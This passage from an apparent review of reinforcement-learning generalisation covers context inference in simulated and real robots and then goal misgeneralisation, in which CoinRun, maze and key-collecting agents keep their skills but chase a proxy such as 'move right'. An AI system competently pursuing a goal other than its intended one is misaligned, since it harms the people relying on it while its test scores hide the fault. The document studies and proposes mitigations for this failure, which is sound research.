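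One test was Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, and the extrapolation tests went down to 0.98 and up to 19.6. The string length also varied. The other test was a two-legged walker with varying gravity and motor strength. Inside the training range, all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.97. The table gives interquartile means outside that range for agents that received measurements such as positions and speeds. The last two columns show the better version of each design.

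| Task | Ordinary DreamerV3 | Given the true context | Separate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Walker | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

When the agents worked from images, the estimator still scored highest in Ball-in-Cup (0.27 against 0.24), but in Walker an agent given the true context scored highest (0.78 against 0.76).

In Ball-in-Cup, the agent with the estimator did better than agents that received the exact gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that the informed agents overfitted to the values they saw in training. Their networks had not received a gravity of 19.6 as input during training. Even the best score outside the training range was far below the scores inside it, so the estimator did not solve extrapolation.

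The ordinary DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory, so it can also pick up information about gravity as it plays. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of adding a separate estimator, not the benefit of inference itself.

Röder and colleagues found better evidence of inference by changing one of the estimate's eight numbers and having the world model predict how the ball would swing with no actions from the agent. The predicted ball swung faster and in a smaller arc, as it would with stronger gravity and a shorter string. The estimate therefore contained usable information about the physics, although that one number combined gravity and string length.

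### Training on few values or changing ones

These agents trained on many values of each factor. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, trained on one value and used known equations to estimate what would have happened at nearby values. If $f(s, a, c)$ is the next state in context $c$, and $c_0$ is the training context, the estimate is

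$$f(s, a, c) \approx f(s, a, c_0) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}(s, a, c_0)\,(c - c_0)$$

The method makes a similar correction to the reward and trains the agent on the altered data.

The method is accurate only near the training value. Suppose the training cart has a mass of 1 kg and gains 1 metre per second from a push. For a 1.2 kg cart, the formula predicts a gain of 0.8 metres per second, close to the true 0.83. For a 2 kg cart, it predicts no gain, while the true figure is 0.5.

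In most of Chapman and colleagues' simulations, the method did about as well as training on real data from nearby contexts and better than training on the single original context. On a pendulum, this held for changes in gravity as well as in the goal. But every agent received the context as an input, so these results concern dynamics that were absent from training but that the agent could observe. Using the method on a robot with a hidden payload would still require a way to estimate the payload.

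*Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) instead changed the context during training episodes and kept it fixed during tests. In training, the context could swing back and forth, drift or jump to a new value. The experiments varied the pole length in CartPole and the position of a load on a two-legged walker and on a racing car. The table gives the interquartile mean return over test contexts inside and outside the training range.

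| Training | CartPole | Walker | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed context, shown to the agent | 429.0 | 31.0 | −85.9 |
| Fixed context, hidden | 410.0 | 91.9 | 103.6 |
| Best changing context, shown | 468.2 | 151.4 | −35.2 |
| Best changing context, hidden | 462.9 | 131.1 | 592.3 |

Changing the context during training helped in every column. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the last two rows show the best of many schedules, chosen using the same final scores, and the racing results come from only five training runs per method.

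Giving the agent the context improved performance in CartPole but greatly reduced it in the racing game. With fixed contexts, it also reduced performance in the walker task, probably because the agent saw only three values in training and overfitted to them. In the racing game, agents given the context learned to drive but got worse later in training. Their low final scores therefore suggest unstable learning and do not show that the load's position was useless.

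The agents trained on changing contexts did not explore more. In CartPole, agents covered between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible states under every training method. Mráz and Biedenkapp think the changes acted as regularisation, which would make the policy more robust. Their tests do not show whether the agents also inferred the context.

### Adapting or playing safe on a real robot

A robot used outside the laboratory may need to infer its dynamics when they seem familiar and move cautiously when they do not. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to do both. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground with varying friction, motor strength and joint errors, and with up to 3 kg of added mass.

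GRAM builds on teacher-student training, in which a teacher policy observes the true context and a student learns to estimate the teacher's encoding of it from recent movements. GRAM adds two things:

1. A cautious mode. In part of the training, the policy receives a fixed code $z_{\text{rob}}$ instead of an estimate, while an adversary learns to push the robot in the most disruptive directions. The policy learns to stay upright whenever it receives this code.
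2. A measure of doubt. The estimator produces several estimates from the same movements. They tend to agree in familiar conditions and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. If $\hat{\mu}$ is their mean, the policy receives

$$\hat{z} = \alpha\,\hat{\mu} + (1 - \alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}}$$

where $\alpha$ is close to 1 when the estimates agree and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

The team compared GRAM with ordinary teacher-student training, robust training against an adversary, and domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many random contexts. The table gives normalised returns in simulation. "Near" tests included 6 kg of added mass and a 5-degree slope, and "far" tests included 9 kg and a 10-degree slope.

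| Method | Training range | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-student | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the measure of doubt | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Teacher-student training scored almost the same as domain randomisation in all three columns, so estimating the context added very little in these tests, even inside the training range. Robust training scored somewhat lower in familiar conditions but much higher in unfamiliar ones, like the cart with strong damping.

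GRAM combined most of the strengths of both, mainly because it trained the two modes together. Removing the uncertainty estimate lowered the score only in the far tests, from 0.58 to 0.55.

The best method also depended on the training range. When the team extended the added mass in training to 9 kg, robust training was too cautious. Teacher-student training now did best with the same 9 kg load as before, because the student had learned to recognise it.

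On the real robot, all three methods that the team tested completed every trial in four moderate conditions, such as gentle slopes. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average to walk six metres, robust training 8.7 and teacher-student training 9.4. Three harder conditions separated them more clearly:

| Condition | GRAM | Robust training | Teacher-student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
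| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GRAM and robust training were both clearly better than teacher-student training. The evidence that GRAM beat robust training is weaker. All three of their failures came under robust training, but this would happen about 11% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. The robot with robust training also carried the 9 kg payload in every trial, so success with the payload does not show that a robot has identified its load. Queeney and colleagues attribute the failures under robust training to a wide, cautious gait that got the robot stuck.

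### Separating robustness from inference

A good score on tasks with hidden dynamics can mean that the agent inferred the hidden factor, that it found one way of acting that works for every value of the factor, or that the factor hardly mattered. Several comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

| Comparison on the same test tasks | What a clear difference suggests |
|---|---|
| An agent trained at one value, tested there and at other values | The factor matters to an agent that has not prepared for it |
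| Agents trained on many values, with and without memory | Past steps help, probably because they reveal the factor |
| An agent that has to infer the factor and one that receives it | Inference is slow or inaccurate, or the agents differ in how well they use the information |
| One general agent and a specialist for each value | A single policy loses return, through missing information or difficulty in learning |

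Comparing agents with and without memory is the most direct test of whether an agent infers the hidden factor, but neither outcome is conclusive. Equal scores may mean that robust behaviour is enough, or that the current state already reveals the factor, as in Wind. Resetting position and velocity during an episode can expose the second case. A better score with memory may not come from inference, because memory can also help in other ways, such as by smoothing out noisy sensor readings.

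An experimenter can test inference more directly by giving the agent a false history. For example, the experimenter could take an agent that is about to move a 1 kg cart and replace its memory with that of an agent that has been pushing a 4 kg cart. If the agent infers mass and acts on it, it will brake too strongly and arrive late. If it uses one rule for every mass, it will drive as usual. The tampering experiment of Röder and colleagues was similar, but it changed the world model's predictions with the agent's actions switched off. It showed that the estimate contained information about gravity and string length. A further test would be needed to show how the policy's actions depend on that estimate.

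## Agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal

A low score on new tasks can mean that an agent has lost its skills, or that it has kept them and is using them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Suppose two agents in the platform game each collect the coin on half of the test levels. On the other half, one agent falls into gaps, while the other clears every gap, runs past the coin and stops at the far wall. Their returns are equal, but practice at jumping would help only the agent that falls.

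Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent continues to act capably on new tasks but earns little reward because it appears to optimise something else. This other objective is called a proxy if it was correlated with the reward in training. Goal misgeneralisation is different from the failure caused by a badly written reward function, where an agent can score highly while doing something nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than lost skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes, while an incapable one mainly causes accidents.

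### Why more held-out levels do not help

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Take one policy that heads for the coin and another that heads right, and suppose they press each button with the same probability in every state that either can reach on such levels. The argument that an i.i.d. split cannot separate them is short:

1. On any level the generator can produce, the two policies start from the same states, choose the same actions and so reach the same next states with the same probabilities.
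2. Their expected returns on that level are therefore equal.
3. Every held-out level from the generator is a level of this kind, so the averages are equal too:

$$J(\pi_{\text{coin}}, C) = J(\pi_{\text{right}}, C) \quad \text{for every set } C \text{ of levels from the generator}$$

The policies produce the same episodes on the generator's levels, so even ten million test levels would not distinguish them, nor would measuring distance or speed instead of return. They can differ only in states that those levels never lead to, such as one where the coin lies behind the character.

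Real agents rarely match so exactly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a version of the argument that compares goals instead of individual policies. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on those distributions, and that on some other distribution every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the second goal on that other distribution. The result shows only that this can happen. Which agent emerges depends on what the network and the learning algorithm learn most easily, and the result would not apply to a method that reliably favoured the intended goal.

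A generator that only occasionally places the coin away from the right-hand end is nearly as uninformative. If the coin lies elsewhere on 1% of levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most one percentage point of its success rate. In a test with 10,000 levels, the success rate on the 100 or so levels with a misplaced coin would reveal the problem, but the overall average would still look excellent.

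Moving the coin from its usual position leaves the reward function unchanged, so the agent needs no description of a new goal. A single policy, going to the coin, is optimal on both the training and the test levels. A lack of information therefore cannot explain a low score here, although it can explain one in the corridor with a hidden reward.

### CoinRun with a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than agents need to close the ordinary generalisation gap in this game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The team then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

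The team also trained agents that differed in how many of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. With just 2% of such levels, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. Separating the coin from the right-hand end in about 2,000 levels made more difference than the wide variation already present across the 100,000 layouts, which never separated the two.

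An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have slightly affected their behaviour.

Interpreting the score requires a baseline of this kind. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it on 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's lead of 3.6 points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent, which jumped against the right-hand wall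 indefinitely. Making the coin invisible is a better control than the random policy, because it keeps the agent's skill the same and changes only whether the agent can see the coin.

### Cheese, gems and keys

The same team modified Procgen's Maze so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was then moved to a random place, the agent still went to the corner. The team also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size. Larger regions improved performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but agents kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was not always in the corner during their training.

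In another version, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position could not serve as a cue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the only route to the gem passed through the line. It had followed the colour of its training target instead of the shape.

In Keys and Chests, adapted from Heist, the proxy goal of collecting keys is itself useful, because the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and every chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys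 in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Collecting spare keys takes time, which lowers the discounted return. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a detour of 100 steps reduces the next chest's discounted value by about 10%. The agent's behaviour can therefore change a lot while its return falls only slightly, and counting the keys it carries would show the change more clearly. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to collect keys because keys appear more often than rewards and are therefore easier to learn from.

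Language models show a related tendency, though probably for a different reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in grid worlds with a key but no door. The key still influenced the agent's behaviour, perhaps because its earlier training had associated keys with progress in games.

### Two goals inside one agent

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return and guides the actor's learning. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies in CoinRun.

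The first experiment recorded the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The second experiment made the end wall permeable. An actor whose goal matched the critic's predictions would have stayed beside the wall, where the predicted return was highest. Instead, all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it passed through and continued right.

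The actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's predictions fit "be next to the wall". Someone who examines the critic to learn an agent's goal may therefore mispredict what the actor will do. Even a critic with accurate predictions would not guarantee that the actor has the right goal.

### What decides which goal an agent learns

The yellow gem result raises the question of why the agent chose by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained PPO agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of these objects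 had shapes or a colour that no agent had trained on.

The agents could have behaved erratically on unfamiliar pairs, since nothing in training required consistent choices. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices with

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores one more than $B$, and $B$ one more than $C$, the formula predicts that the agent will choose $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time each, and $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time. The preferences were largely coherent, since scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

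Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the opposite of the result with the gem. The two findings are compatible because individual features also differed in strength, with a cross the most influential and black the least. A thin diagonal line may therefore be a weaker cue than bright yellow, though nobody has tested that explanation.

Agents trained on one object and then another also continued to favour features of the first, even when the second did not share them. When the two objects did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would rely even more on the shape and learn little preference for black. An agent's behaviour on its latest training tasks is therefore not enough to predict which objects it will pursue elsewhere.

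Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by assigning a value to each feature and simulating how training would change those values. With 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, it predicted choices better than the alternatives they tried. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also worked for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the variation. The study used one kind of network, one algorithm and one training run per agent, and its finding about shape may reflect the tendencies of convolutional networks.

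### A definition that does not rely on intuition

A definition of pursuing the wrong goal must require more than that the agent optimises some other reward. For almost any behaviour, someone could write a reward function that rewards the agent for exactly what it does, so even an agent that wanders at random would meet that condition. Seeing an agent run past a coin is therefore not enough to conclude that it has another goal.

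Langosco and colleagues avoid this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Under the agent explanation, a policy is trying to earn one of a limited set of rewards $R$. Under the device explanation, a fixed rule $d$ turns observations into actions without any goal. Each explanation is a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

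The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal.

The team tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward function gave a reward for reaching one particular cell, and the devices reacted only to the type of cell directly ahead. Lower numbers in the middle columns of the table mean a better explanation.

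| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of the agent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Moves mostly at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

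The calculation correctly classed the wandering policy as a device. It classed the policy that went to the old position as an agent, and the low reward then showed that this agent was pursuing the wrong goal. However, the team scripted all four behaviours, and the list of candidate rewards included the correct one for each goal-directed behaviour. The check shows that the definition sorts clear cases, which is much easier than sorting the behaviour of trained networks in CoinRun.

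Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights over possible goals are generally hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. They also consider the division into agents and devices restrictive, since a system of several agents does not fit it naturally. For Procgen, they relied on watching what the agents did. Friedl and colleagues define the failure without such weights, but they require the agent to be optimal for the trained goal in training and for some other goal on the new tasks. Real agents make occasional mistakes, so they would not strictly meet that standard.

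### Objections to calling the goal wrong

In training levels with the coin at the right, the rewards fitted both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end equally well, so calling the agent's goal "wrong" arguably expresses only the designer's judgement. This objection is strongest for the yellow gem, because nothing in training indicated whether the target's shape or its colour mattered. Langosco and colleagues call that result a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines. In CoinRun, the game's code specifies the reward for every position of the coin, so the low return on test levels does not depend on anyone's judgement. But the agent learned only from the rewards and never had access to the code, so it would be unfair to describe its choice as an error of reasoning. Training produced a policy unsuited to its purpose, and the designer had no warning from the scores.

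Another difficulty is that several proxies can fit the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be moving right, looking for a tall wall or avoiding whatever lies on the left. Langosco and colleagues reply that a demonstration needs only one plausible proxy. That is enough to show that the agent was competent and was not pursuing the coin, but predicting what it will do in another modified game requires an experiment that separates the proxies, as the one with the permeable wall did.

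Finally, the researchers chose test levels where they expected the proxy to fail, so these experiments do not estimate how often agents outside the laboratory pursue wrong goals. They do show that agents can pursue a wrong goal even after succeeding on thousands of varied levels. The results with the enlarged cheese region partly answer the objection, because agents kept following the proxy even though it had failed in some of their training mazes.

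### Training against the worst level

Including more levels with a misplaced coin would help, but a designer may not know which levels matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting an adversary find them. They call a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal has a true-goal return more than $C$ below the best possible. If the proxy goal is to reach the corner, most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but a maze with the cheese in the corner is not.

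The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and that training achieves an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return in deployment.

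For example, let $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.01, $\beta$ be 1 and $C$ be 0.8. A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing on 99% of the training levels and at most 1 point on each of the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best. In deployment, it can lose more than 0.8. Like the result of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that this can happen.

The alternative is to minimise regret, which is the optimality gap on a single level: the amount by which the policy's return falls short of the best possible there. For each policy $\pi$, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ with the highest average regret, $G(\pi;\Lambda)$. Training then looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

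$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. An agent that ignored the cheese could not come that close to the minimum, because the adversary would give it only mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

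This guarantee is consistent with the argument about indistinguishable policies because it assumes that the designer can generate levels that distinguish the policies, even without knowing which levels do so, and that the reward is correct on those levels. The guarantee does not cover levels that the designer's system cannot produce. It is also weaker when the agent cannot see part of the level, because some regret is then unavoidable.

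### How the method performed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three small mazes they designed. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and collecting the dish alone ended the episode without a reward. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. An agent could open at most three chests on either kind of level, so a difference in the maximum could not explain a lower score.

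The team compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- Domain randomisation took levels at random from a mixture with a fixed share of distinguishing levels.
- PLR, or prioritised level replay, kept levels with high estimated regret and trained on them again.
- ACCEL did the same and also made small edits to those levels, such as moving walls. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

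With domain randomisation, agents learned the right goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with less. When ACCEL used the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

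In the dish maze, agents trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time per training step, because they required extra episodes to estimate regret.

The method fell short of the theorem in several ways:

- When distinguishing levels were too rare, the adversary seldom or never found one to repeat. ACCEL could overcome this, even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture, but only when its edits could create them.
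- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best return. The estimate was the highest return that any episode had reached on the level so far. Agents rarely scored well on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked levels on which the agent could have done much better.
- Some trained agents had blind spots. They reached the cheese in most positions in a maze but failed when it was in a few others.

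An adversary that minimises return trains agents less effectively than one that looks for high regret. In the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that the return-minimising adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. No policy can score on these unsolvable mazes, so agents learned little. An adversary that looks for high regret does not favour them because their regret is zero.

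### Asking someone for help

When designers cannot anticipate how deployment will differ from training, an agent might ask for help in situations that look unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun, using an agent that had trained with the coin at the right. When it asked for help, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the action.

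Asking helped, but asking when the agent seemed uncertain about its action was less effective than asking equally often at random. An agent that asked when uncertain usually did so at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when an anomaly detector flagged unusual images or unusual activity in the agent's network worked about as well as asking at random.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a helper on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A helper that received the picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A helper that received only the agent's internal features asked more often without the coin than with it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's network may not represent the coin at all. If so, "pursuing the wrong goal" fairly describes the behaviour but misrepresents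 its cause, since the coin was never available to the agent as a goal. The evidence is indirect, because ledges may have been easier for the helper to use, and the comparison with invisible coins suggests that some agents respond slightly to the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues asked a person about the goal instead of the next action. Their system used 50 test levels, without rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for the coin. A person chose between them by comparing example pictures. After 100,000 more training steps on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin on 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that maximised the average of both candidates, without human input, reached 65.42%. These results involve training on the test environment, so they are not zero-shot. The company behind the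 study keeps its algorithm proprietary, which makes the result hard to check or extend.

### What a benchmark has to add

A benchmark can detect a wrong goal only if it includes levels on which the cues that went together in training come apart. It also needs separate measurements of skill and of goal, because return combines them. In the platform game, these could be:

| Measurement | What it indicates |
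|---|---|
| Success on new levels with the coin at the right | Whether the agent has the basic skills |
| Success with the coin moved | Whether it earns the reward when the cues disagree |
| Success on the same levels with an invisible coin | How often it would reach the coin by accident |
| Share of moved-coin levels on which it reaches the far wall | Whether it competently pursues the proxy |
| Success of an agent trained with random coins | How hard the moved-coin levels are |

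An agent has probably learned to go right if it does well on the first measurement, reaches the far wall on most moved-coin levels, and collects the coin no more often than it would if the coin were invisible. If it often dies or gets stuck on the moved-coin levels, it more likely misses the coin because it has lost skill.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly confirmed that their agents still did well on ordinary levels, then scored them on distinguishing levels as if the goal were to reach the corner or the dish. This proxy score rose where the true return fell. Keys and Chests had no equally clear proxy score, so the researchers counted the keys an agent carried. Carrying more than three suggested that the agent was overcollecting, since it could never open more than three chests.

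To make these measurements, an experimenter has to think of the right proxy. Testing every pair of objects, as Brown and Young did, requires less guesswork but works only when there are few possible cues. Reading the policy can suggest other proxies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree agent trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Inspecting the tree showed that its rules were enough to solve that layout but that the agent had not learned the general task. The next step was to test the agent with the goal and the lava in new positions. Large neural networks have no such readable rules, so an experimenter has to reason about the training set or search for levels with high regret to find levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy.
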